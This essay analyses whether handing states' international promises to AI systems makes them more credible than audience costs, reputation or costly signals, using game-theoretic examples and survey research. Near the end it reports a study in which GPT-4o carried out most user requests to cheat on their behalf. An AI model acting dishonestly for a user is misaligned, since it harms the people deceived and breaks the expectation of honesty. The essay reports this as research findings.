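# Whether AI delegation makes states' promises more credible than audience costs, reputation and costly signals do

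## Why promises between states are hard to believe, and what handing one to a machine means

A commitment between states is a pledge to do or not do something in the future. It is credible if the other side believes the state will carry it out. Commitments include threats, which promise harm if the other side acts, and assurances, which promise restraint. States need both kinds, and both depend on being believed. A threat to defend an ally won't deter an attacker who thinks it is a bluff, and an assurance that a growing army will stay at home won't calm neighbours who doubt it. Within a country, courts and police penalise those who break contracts. No such authority exists above states, so governments need another way to make their promises credible.

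Governments have several ways to make their promises believable. Voters may punish a leader who breaks a public promise (audience costs), and other states may stop trusting a country with a bad record (reputation). A legislature or a court may prevent a leader from breaking the promise. A state may also put something valuable where it will lose it if it cheats (a hostage). A newer proposal is AI delegation, in which a state has an AI system carry out its promise so that officials no longer decide case by case. Whether that would make promises more believable than the older tools do, or would mainly add errors and rigidity, depends first on why states doubt one another.

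### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars recur when their costs mean there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one.

One reason is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have a motive to exaggerate both, since a state that looks tougher gets a better deal. Their statements are therefore a poor guide to either, and a state may demand too much of an opponent that turns out to be willing to fight.

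The other reason is the commitment problem, which exists even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. A deal to leave each other alone would suit them both. But without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the deal, because each knows the other will be tempted to shoot him in the back.

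Shifts in power create the same difficulty between states. Fearon suggests that before 1914, Russian leaders might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany that they would not press too hard in the Balkans once their army had grown. The promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have forced Austria to give way and so would have pressed, whatever its leaders had intended when they made the promise. Fearon claims only that this problem made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

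Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Suppose two states bargain over a territory in one period after another. War would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value, and the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go up by Δ and stay there. The rising state can give away everything it has today. What it cannot do is promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then win by force. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one does better to fight at once whenever

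Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

that is, whenever the advantage of fighting while still strong exceeds what the fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in the other side's chances is enough. Nobody in this calculation is mistaken about anything.

Better information can even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s, which made repeated concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

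Doubt about what a state wants differs from doubt about what it will later be tempted to do, and each needs a different remedy. Evidence can settle the first, but the second remains until something changes the state's future incentives or options. In practice the two overlap, partly because wants change. Governments fall, and leaders who meant well may come to enjoy an advantage they never expected to have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI, treats this change as a separate problem. A sincere assurance can still fail if a different government, or the same one with different intentions, later holds the power.

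### Four kinds of cost, and foreclosure

Most of the traditional remedies make a promise credible by attaching a cost to it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these costs by whether the state incurs them when it makes the promise or afterwards, and by whether they depend on how it then behaves. Earlier writers had worked with only two of the resulting four types, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek added the other two and tested all four in survey experiments.

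| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Guarding and running that base year after year |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the state can earn some of it back | Bomb shelters, which repay part of their price if the state does go to war |
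| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat that costs a leader support if the leader backs down |

Real signals usually mix the types. Sending troops to a border spends money that can't be recovered, raises the chance of winning a war, and may embarrass a leader who later brings them home.

Quek's examples concern threats. In an assurance, a reducible cost is one the state recovers by *not* attacking. For example, a third party might hold the state's assets and return them only as long as the state doesn't attack. Those assets are a hostage in the sense used above.

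The column on later conduct matters most for the commitment problem. An observer may learn something about the payer's intentions from sunk and instalment costs, but these costs don't change the state's later choice, because the money is spent or owed whichever way it decides. Tied hands and reducible costs change that choice if they are large enough to outweigh the temptation to break the promise.

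*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these categories to AI policy. It classes a public pledge to test AI models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Keeping track of the AI chips in data centres is an instalment cost, and spending on models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost. All of these are promises about AI that officials still have to keep.

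Unlike the four costs, foreclosure removes the option of breaking the promise instead of penalizing it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) similarly distinguishes "soft" devices, which change an actor's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its options. The standard example of a hard device is an invading army that burns its boats. The soldiers can no longer retreat, whereas a fine for retreating would have let them decide to pay it and leave. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to crush its rivals, and they regard these as an especially strong way of tying one's hands.

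"Difficult or impossible" covers a wide range of constraints. Nearly anything that binds a state has an undoing cost, which is whatever the state must spend to override, switch off, retrain, replace or bypass it. If that cost is low, the supposed foreclosure is only a small penalty, and an observer should treat it as one.

### Three forms of AI delegation

A machine could take over a promise in at least three ways, and they do not do the same job.

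A machine could carry out a state's promise by acting when a condition is met. The best-known precedent, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", predates modern AI. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack had incapacitated the leadership. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites it as a case of automation making a threat of retaliation credible. Such a machine removes the option of doing nothing, so it suits threats, as well as assurances that require a state to act. Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. A machine could carry out this kind of assurance by making the transfer automatically once the state's lead passed an agreed point.

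An AI system could refuse forbidden orders. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how an AI system should behave. They liken this to treaty-following AI, agents that obey their state unless an order would breach a named treaty. They also revive Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of an "active shield", a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an attack. Refusal comes closest to ruling out aggression, to the extent that the state depends on that machine to commit it.

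A machine could also leave its state free to break a promise but penalise it for doing so. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres if sensors detect that their owner has launched a first strike. In Quek's terms, this ties the state's hands, with a machine rather than angry voters imposing the penalty. The nearest diplomatic parallel, as Patell and Guest note, is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a party had reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

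The case for using AI instead of a tripwire or a treaty clause, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, is that AI agents could carry out promises with complicated conditions, including promises that are hard to write down as complete contracts. They can also bind themselves in ways that people cannot. For example, a system could erase a secret that someone had shown it, which a human inspector could not do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* adds that such tools can support contracts without a central authority, which is useful for states because they have no such authority above them.

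### An example with numbers

A small game lets us compare the tools. Its structure comes from Patell and Guest, and its figures are invented. State A will soon gain a large military lead over State B, and it promises not to exploit it. A may be aggressive or restrained. A knows which it is, but B thinks the two are equally likely. B sees whatever A has done to back up its promise, then either attacks before A gains the lead or waits. If B waits, A gains the lead and decides whether to keep its word.

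| Outcome | Aggressive A | Restrained A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| B waits and A exploits its lead | 100 | 0 | −150 |
| B waits and A keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B loses 40 for certain if it attacks and an expected 150*r* if it waits, where *r* is the probability that A will exploit the lead. B therefore attacks if it thinks *r* is above 40/150, or about 27%. Patell and Guest derive this rule in general form, as the loss from war divided by the loss from exploitation. They apply it to the risk that a restrained government turns aggressive before the lead arrives, but the arithmetic is the same for any source of risk.

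If nothing backs the promise, *r* is one half. Waiting would cost B 75 on average, so it attacks, and both states lose 40. A restrained A loses 40 even though it would never have broken the promise. An aggressive A would also bind itself beforehand if it could, since keeping the promise would leave it with 0 instead of a loss of 40. But once B has waited, an aggressive A gets 100 by breaking the promise and 0 by keeping it.

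The same numbers illustrate both kinds of doubt. If A could prove that it was restrained and would stay so, B would wait, and information alone would have solved the problem. If B learned that A was aggressive, it would attack with more confidence, as Powell's account of Britain would suggest. If B were certain that A was restrained today but saw a 30% chance that A would become aggressive before the lead arrived, it would still attack, because 30% is above the threshold for attacking.

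An aggressive A will keep its promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least 100, whoever imposes it. A device that physically prevents exploitation can keep the peace if B thinks it is likely enough to work. If B believes that the device would stop an aggressive A with probability *q*, the remaining risk is (1 − *q*)/2. This falls to B's threshold when *q* is about 47%, so the device would keep the peace even if B expected it to fail slightly more often than not. If B were sure that A was aggressive, 73% would be enough. The main reason to take imperfect machines seriously is that an assurance can be far from certain and still be sufficient.

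The same arithmetic shows that B is not always close to attacking. If B sees only an even chance that A's lead will materialise, the risk drops to 25% and B waits without any promise. If war would cost each side 120, which may be more realistic for nuclear powers, B would tolerate a risk of up to 80%. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war over such technology to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one, as B would be doing. The example describes a hard case, and its figures are useful for comparing remedies but not for forecasting wars.

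### The argument for delegation

Powell compares states to two firms in a contract dispute. Arbitration would save both firms the expense of a trial, but only if the loser can't still go to court. States have no court to make their bargains binding. The case for AI delegation is that a machine inside state A might make A's promise to state B binding. B would then have less need to guess what A's leaders want, how A's voters would react, or who will govern A in ten years.

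For that to follow, four things have to be true.

1. The state cannot cheaply undo the delegation.
2. The machine does what the state promised.
3. The other side can know both of these things.
4. The promise stays worth keeping in cases that nobody foresaw.

The example illustrates the first premise with numbers. If A can retrain or replace its machine for 30, an aggressive A will spend the 30 to take the 100, for a net gain of 70, and B can work this out as easily as A can. The second premise concerns the machine's performance. A system that A could never switch off would still not reassure B if it could not tell a forbidden order from a permitted one.

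Doubts about these two premises compound. Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that A cannot bypass the machine and, if so, an 80% chance that the machine will work as promised. The promise then has a 64% chance of holding, the risk of exploitation is 18%, and B waits. If both chances are 65%, the risk is 29% and B attacks. These percentages depend on the third premise, because B acts on what it can establish. If B cannot examine the machine, B's estimate will be roughly what it was with only A's word, even if the machine is flawless.

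The fourth premise matters for the credibility of A's promise as well as for A itself, which will have to live with the consequences. A government that expects to regret its promise in some emergency will want to keep an override, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that automated commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. A could also use an override meant for emergencies to break its promise once it gains its lead.

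## Domestic audience costs

Any group that can punish a leader for breaking a public promise can impose audience costs, whether it is an electorate, a parliament, a party committee or a few generals. If these costs were always large, states would have little need for AI to bind them to their promises.

### How a public threat becomes credible

The theory comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which treats a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down damages a leader politically at home, and the damage grows as the public confrontation continues. One of Fearon's examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television, after which he could not drop the matter without the whole country noticing.

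For example, suppose a leader demands territory worth 20 and threatens war over it. War would leave a resolved leader 10 worse off and an unresolved one 30 worse off. If backing down carries no penalty, neither type of leader will fight once the other side refuses, and the other side knows it.

Now suppose that a leader who backs down loses 20 in support. The resolved leader would rather fight, and lose 10, than back down. The unresolved leader would still back down, so a bluff now wins 20 if the other side gives way and loses 20 if it doesn't. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if the other side gives way more than half the time. In the standard version of the theory, which *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* summarises, only leaders who place a high value on fighting start such a crisis, and the target revises its beliefs accordingly.

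Larger audience costs change what leaders do as well as what they reveal. If the audience cost were 40, even the unresolved leader would fight. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that the penalty for backing down can exceed the loss of approval from fighting by so much that a president would prefer a war that he or she will not win. Most research compares a leader who backs down with one who never made a threat. Trager and Vavreck also compared backing down with fighting, the choice a leader faces once the threat is public.

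Following through on a threat can be less popular than holding back. In a survey experiment about a North Korean chemical attack on Okinawa, a fictional American president had warned beforehand that all military options were on the table. Respondents disapproved more if he then used nuclear weapons than if he used conventional ones. He lost no support by responding conventionally after this vague warning, but he did lose support if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons.

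Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships. Later studies have tested whether audiences punish leaders who back down and whether democracies have this advantage.

### What survey experiments have found

Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect punishment will avoid making threats they may have to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem by embedding experiments in public opinion surveys. Respondents judged a leader's handling of an imaginary crisis in which the leader either stayed out or escalated and then backed down. The audience cost is the difference in approval between the two. Tomz found such costs across a wide range of conditions.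 They grew with the level of escalation and were especially evident among politically active citizens. Preliminary evidence suggested that people punished empty threats because they cared about the international reputation of their country or its leader.

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with around 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. They found a penalty in all seven, although the combined estimate was only about half the size of the original American one. Party loyalty may not protect a leader from this penalty. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019) reported that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for empty threats in a 2016 experiment.

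When voters disapprove more of a leader who backs down than of one who stays out, they may dislike the threat itself or the failure to carry it out. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues separated the two in an additional experiment, following a design by Kertzer and Brutger, by including a leader who made a threat and carried it out. Compared with staying out, this raised approval in three countries, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in the other two. Hawkish respondents tended to reward it and dovish ones to punish it. A leader who breaks an assurance of restraint is both belligerent and inconsistent, and hawks may forgive the inconsistency because they like the belligerence.

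Leaders can also avoid some of the penalty. Levendusky and Horowitz found in 2012 that the public is more forgiving when a president cites new information to justify backing down. Lin-Greenberg later found that a leader can reduce the penalty by substituting a milder measure, such as air strikes or sanctions, for the promised invasion. An opponent therefore has to consider both how much voters dislike a retreat and how easily the leader could explain it.

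Audience costs can make a threat credible only if the other side knows about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether an adversary's public expects these costs. They had 1,404 Americans read about a foreign country that wanted the United States to remove a military base from a neighbouring state. In half the versions, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the rest the leader made no threat. Respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval at home by 28.6 percentage points. The expected drop was not statistically different between a dictatorship (30.0 points) and a democracy (27.1 points).

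Before respondents learned how the crisis ended, Takei and colleagues also asked them how likely an attack was if the base stayed. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. This is only limited support for the theory, because a threat can be alarming for reasons unrelated to voters, and the experiment compared threats with silence without varying how much the leader stood to lose at home. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, whereas Fearon's theory depends on what foreign leaders perceive.

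### Real crises and dictatorships

Actual crises offer much less support. If the theory explains the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders gave way partly because they saw that retreating would damage Kennedy politically at home. Takei and colleagues cite two works that suggest otherwise. According to Trachtenberg, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not give serious weight to American domestic politics. Snyder and Borghard describe behaviour suggesting that Khrushchev did not understand Kennedy's audience costs at all.

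In case studies of crises since 1945, domestic audience costs hardly ever played a major part. Leaders tend to think it unwise to make threats that unambiguously commit them. Voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what their leader said, and they may resent a national humiliation even if their leader made no explicit threat.

Statistical studies haven't settled whether democracies win more crises, as Fearon's argument implies they should. Takei and colleagues, who cite Downes and Sechser among others, regard the evidence as inconclusive at best. This is partly because an opponent who expects a state to stand firm may concede before a crisis begins. Such cases never enter the data, so the remaining crises understate the effect of audience costs. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence.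 The experiments avoid this problem, but their respondents judge imaginary leaders and have nothing at stake.

A democratic advantage may also be hard to find because many dictators face domestic audiences too. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that leaders can generate audience costs if a domestic group can and will act together against them, the group considers backing down worse than never having made the threat, and foreigners can see that the group might punish the leader.

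Insiders find it hard to act together because nobody wants to be the only rebel. Those who dislike a decision will keep quiet if the ruler controls the secret police, but they can talk to one another and organise if a party or junta controls them. The officials who removed Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the KGB's cooperation. Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

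Weeks analysed military disputes and found that democracies signalled resolve no better than most kinds of autocracy. Only personalist dictatorships, in which one ruler can stop the elite from organising, and certain monarchies did worse than democracies. New democracies and unstable autocracies also signalled resolve less well than stable regimes, since outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone could remove the leader. Experiments in China, including one by Li and Chen, and in Russia, by Smetana, suggest that audience costs exist in dictatorships too. But Takei and colleagues point out that without regular competitive elections, citizens who disapprove of a leader may have no way to threaten the leader's job.

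### Promises of restraint

Nearly all of this research concerns threats. For an assurance, what matters is the penalty for acting after promising not to. Levy and colleagues tested this in 2015 by asking Americans about a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then went in. The president lost support, though less than one who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Quek also found in an experiment that the public punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace.

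The finding may not be stable. In the summer of 2021, Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). Respondents still punished a leader who abandoned a threat, but they supported a leader who had promised to stay out and then went in no less than one who had behaved consistently.

Even the original result involved a fairly easy case, because intervening in a foreign conflict may bring voters little except costs, so they have reason to dislike it whatever the president promised. The assurances that matter most for advanced AI are promises not to exploit a large advantage over a rival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if breaking it appeared to benefit the United States.

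The survey experiment cited against this doubt measured a loss of reputation abroad. Americans judged military build-ups by China and Japan that broke earlier commitments to peace, and became less willing to believe those countries' future commitments. This is little evidence about whether people would turn against their own government for a breach that made them safer or richer.

Many voters may not punish a broken promise. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, points out that audiences hold strong views about policies themselves, whether or not they are consistent with past commitments. And if voters punish broken promises because they worry about the country's reputation, as Tomz's preliminary evidence suggests, that motive will weaken once the country is too powerful to need much trust from others. Patell and Guest still expect some cost to remain, since Americans might not want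 their country to become a tyrannical hegemon when it could prosper without dominating anyone, but they think this cost is probably too small to make an assurance credible by itself.

Such a cost could be far too small to make a promise credible. In the earlier example, suppose State A makes its promise to State B in public, and A's leaders would lose 20 in domestic support if they broke it. An aggressive A would gain 100 by breaking the promise, so it would still gain 80 overall. The risk of exploitation therefore stays at 50%, and B still attacks.

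B can't learn much from the promise either. A restrained A would make it to avoid being attacked, and so would an aggressive A that didn't mean it. This differs from the threat example, where a leader who didn't mean the threat had a reason to stay silent.

Patell and Guest find an exception. Only a restrained state will make the promise if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its lead unused, and the penalty is large enough that it would also rather fight at once than break its promise. With the figures used here, the penalty would have to be at least 140, seven times the assumed audience cost.

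Suppose instead that half of the possible aggressive governments would gain only 15 from exploiting the lead, while the other half would gain 100. A penalty of 20 deters the first group. The overall risk falls from 50% to 25%, just under B's limit of about 27%, so B waits. Audience costs may therefore help if B thinks that A's leaders are only mildly tempted, but they don't deter the governments B has most reason to fear.

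### Adding a machine

AI delegation might make promises credible where no domestic audience would punish a leader for breaking them. It would be needed most in personalist dictatorships, and for promises to rivals that voters would be happy to see broken. But a dictator who can jail disloyal ministers can also jail engineers who refuse to retrain the system, so delegation may be easiest to undo in the states whose leaders face the weakest audiences. It would add more credibility there if overriding the system required something the ruler's subordinates could not supply.

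A democratic government may need many people's cooperation to change an important AI system, and some of them may object or talk to the press. But if most voters favour breaking the promise, the government can present the change as a patriotic necessity. An AI system can replace audience costs only to the extent that it keeps working when both the government and the public want to get rid of it.

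Where voters do care about the promise, delegating to AI could make a breach easier to see. A leader who has given a vague assurance can argue that a new deployment or cyber operation doesn't violate it. That argument is harder to make if the government has published the rule its AI agents follow and then has to switch off a safeguard to get around it. The override would also show that the breach was deliberate. For example, if voters would ordinarily notice only half of all violations, an audience cost of 20 would give the leader an expected penalty of 10. If the AI system made every violation public, the expected penalty would rise to 20.

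It would still be only 20, however. Visibility lets voters impose whatever punishment they are willing to impose, but it doesn't make them more willing. Visibility also depends on how the state evades its promise. Switching off a well-known system may attract attention, but secretly retraining it, or building a second one without the safeguard, may not. A leader can also admit to the override but claim that new intelligence made it necessary, the kind of excuse Levendusky and Horowitz found voters inclined to accept.

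Delegation also lets leaders blame the AI system for a broken promise. A government that wanted to break its promise could say that the system had malfunctioned or misread the treaty, and that officials had to step in. If this excuse cut the audience cost from 20 to 10, the shortfall in the example would grow from 80 to 90. The excuse would be especially useful with a complicated system, because few voters could judge whether the fault was real. None of the audience-cost experiments described above involved a machine, so they do not show how voters would divide the blame.

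Blaming the machine could sometimes make a promise more credible. A leader who wants to honour an unpopular assurance may face pressure from hawks to exploit the country's advantage, and can deflect some of it by saying that the AI system will refuse the order. If voters would otherwise impose a penalty of 15 for restraint, shifting the blame to the machine reduces the total penalty for keeping the promise by 15. Credibility depends on the difference between the penalty for breaking a promise and the penalty for keeping it, and delegation could change both.

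For threats, shifting the blame undermines Fearon's mechanism. A public threat is informative because the leader personally stands to lose from backing down. If a machine decides whether to retaliate, and voters blame it for whatever follows, the threat no longer puts the leader's career at risk. Resolved and unresolved leaders could then install the same machine at the same political risk. An opponent would learn little about either leader and would have to judge the threat by the machine alone.

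The audience and the machine can also combine to make a promise credible, provided the leader can't escape one by blaming the other. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 20 in domestic support for overriding its machine, on top of what it loses from the override itself. It will keep its promise if the loss from the override itself is at least 80. If voters accept its excuse for the override, that loss has to be at least 100.

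## Reputation for keeping promises

Foreign governments can also punish a broken promise. They may refuse to make further agreements with a state that has cheated, or insist on harsher terms. A state that expects to need their cooperation therefore has a reason to keep its word even if its own voters don't care. In the running example, an aggressive State A would gain 100 by exploiting its lead over State B. Domestic audience costs offset only 20 of that, so damage to its reputation would have to offset the other 80.

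### What a reputation is worth

Suppose A gains *b* each year from agreements that other states make with it only because they trust it. If A breaks its word, those benefits stop the following year and never return. A also cares less about a benefit the longer it has to wait. Its discount factor, *d*, is the value it puts today on a benefit of 1 next year (in Powell's formula, *d* stood for the damage done by war). By breaking its word, A forfeits

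*bd* + *bd*² + *bd*³ + … = *bd*/(1 − *d*).

If *b* is 5 and *d* is 0.9, A's reputation is worth 45. Audience costs of 20 bring the total penalty to 65, which is less than the 100 that A would gain. An aggressive A therefore breaks its promise, and B, knowing this, attacks.

The value of a reputation depends heavily on patience. If *d* were 0.95, A's reputation would be worth 95, and the combined penalty of 115 would keep even an aggressive A honest. But leaders may be less patient than their countries, since they may not be in office to enjoy the benefits. For a leader who has a one-in-five chance of losing power each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the country's reputation is worth only about 13.

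The formula also assumes that other states never forgive. If they resumed normal dealings after ten years, A would lose about 29 instead of 45.

Here reputation serves as collateral that a state loses if it cheats. It can also serve as evidence, because a state that has often held back when it could have taken more probably has limited ambitions. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that the two uses address different problems. Evidence helps if B is unsure what A wants, but the commitment problem remains unless the reputation is valuable enough to change what A gains by breaking its word.

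### Whether states judge one another by the past

Both uses work only if governments pay attention to what other states did before. Leaders tend to assume that other governments do. In 1975, when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, President Ford responded forcefully to show that the United States was still resolute after its defeat in Vietnam.

Some scholars think efforts to build a reputation for keeping promises are wasted. Jonathan Mercer argued in the 1990s that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of the crisis rather than to the adversary's character, so they don't expect it to retreat again. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. The leaders believed the threats until the military balance shifted in Germany's favour. Whether Britain and France had kept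 earlier commitments did not seem to matter.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that the critics were wrong to look for reputation in what leaders discuss during a crisis. A state's past conduct affects what others believe about its interests. A leader who has concluded that a rival cares little about some territory may later mention only the rival's weak interest, and not the events that revealed it. During a crisis, leaders also concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, because they have already taken the past into account.

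The Falklands War of 1982 illustrates both points. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, expected Britain not to fight for the islands because it had given way over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia. The Argentines discussed these precedents before they invaded. During the crisis they said only that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight, so a historian who studied just those weeks would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered. Britain did fight, which also shows that a reputation can mislead.

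Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo analysed militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. A country that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, after they allowed for how often each country got into disputes. When they left out challenges by the state to which the country had yielded, the increase was about 60%, so bystanders also drew conclusions. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over other issues had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

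These results are compatible with some of the critics' findings, because power and interests may dominate decisions during a crisis while past conduct affects which states face one. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters under certain conditions. It also criticises researchers for concentrating on reputations for resolve and neglecting other kinds.

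That criticism matters here because a state can have a reputation for standing firm without having one for keeping its promises. Evidence from alliances is more relevant. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that honour their alliance commitments are more sought after as partners and get better terms than countries that don't. But alliance partners want something from these countries and can go elsewhere.

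### How power affects assurances

Promises to a rival depend on a reputation for restraint. Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of such a reputation in a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In it, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands, which Japan administers. China threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused, but said it wanted peaceful relations.

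The survey randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. It also varied whether China had kept to a deal that settled a dispute with Vietnam five years earlier or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused China's demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States agreed.

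Chinese superiority made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, though the effect on the assurance was about half as large. A stronger state can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily make another demand later. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents found its assurance more credible and its threat no less credible, and they were about 13% less willing to resist. A powerful state can therefore build a record of restraint without appearing weak.

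In this experiment, the record raised the credibility of China's assurance by roughly a third of a point on a five-point scale, while military superiority lowered it by about a fifth of a point. This is encouraging for a state that is merely stronger than its rival in one region, but it is much weaker evidence about a state with an overwhelming lead. The respondents were also members of the public, who had nothing to lose if they misjudged China.

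### Dominance and changing aims

A lead large enough to exploit may also reduce the value of a good reputation. Repeated dealings give governments a reason to keep their word to one another, but Patell and Guest point out that a state made dominant by AI might stop caring how others treat it. Suppose A's lead reduces the yearly benefit of being trusted from 5 to 1. The value of its reputation then falls from 45 to 9, just as breaking the promise becomes most profitable. B can foresee this while A is still weak and eager for partners, so A's good behaviour in the meantime doesn't reassure B.

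If A expected its lead to last only ten years, it would have some reason to protect its reputation for the years after that. But if the losses began only in the eleventh year, A would value them at about 16 today, even if other states remembered the breach forever.

The other difficulty is that a state's aims can change. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who defeated Austria and France and then spent years building a reputation for restraint. His diplomacy helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia, but his successors undid his work. They also mention Libya. Before Muammar Gaddafi, its leader, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, he sought assurances that the United States wouldn't try to overthrow him. The United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011, under a different president.

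Countries keep some of their reputation when their leaders change. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) reports two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and the other about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Respondents expected a country that had stood firm before to do so again, even under a new leader. They expected it more strongly if the same leader was still in power, but the leader's part of the reputation was only about half as large as the country's. The leader's own record mattered more when the leader had more influence over foreign policy.

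This continuity is valuable in ordinary disputes, where a new leader faces much the same incentives as the last one. It is less reassuring if the new leader will hold far more power than any predecessor did. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals may then assume the worst, because nobody in the government has ever held that much power.

A small chance of such a change can undo the benefit of a good record. Suppose A's past restraint raises B's confidence that A is restrained from 50% to 80%. The risk of exploitation falls to 20%, below B's limit of about 27%, so B waits. But if a restrained A also has a 10% chance of turning aggressive before it gains its lead, the risk rises to 28% and B attacks.

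### What a machine would add

A rule built into a machine could help with both difficulties. If A's AI agents reliably refuse to attack B, they will refuse whether or not A still has anything to gain from B's goodwill. The rule could also still apply after an election or a coup. In the last example, a machine that would stop an aggressive A only half the time would cut the risk from 28% to 14%. A's record had already removed much of B's doubt, so the machine would only have to reduce what remained.

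Patell and Guest note that if a rival expects to catch up with A eventually, the machine has to bind A only until then, provided that a new government can't easily replace the machine first.

Delegation also creates a new problem for reputation, because a newly built AI system has no record. Renshon and colleagues argue that observers attach a reputation to whoever has the most influence over a decision, which could in principle be an organisation or institution as well as a leader. None of their experiments involved a machine. If the same reasoning applies to one, B would have to judge both A's government and the machine. A's record would still help B predict whether the government would interfere with the machine, but it would be a poor guide to how the machine would behave. To predict that, B would need the machine's own record or some way of testing it before A deployed it.

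An AI system used for everyday government work could build a record quickly. It might handle thousands of export licences or fishing disputes in a year, whereas a government may face a serious international crisis only once in a decade. But the finding that yielding over other issues had little effect on territorial challenges is a reason for caution. No one has ever ordered the system to disable B's air defences, so B would be unwise to assume that it would refuse just because it follows the rules on fishing.

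Updating an AI model makes even a long record less useful. A country that changes its leader keeps most of its officials, laws and interests, so its past remains informative. A new AI model may respond differently to the same order even if it shares a name and a manufacturer with the old one. For example, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked AI models to cheat on behalf of users and tried six ways of telling the models to behave honestly. With each of the six, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused most requests for maximum cheating. Its successor, GPT-4o, carried out most of them with five of the six, so anyone who had relied on GPT-4's record would have misjudged it.

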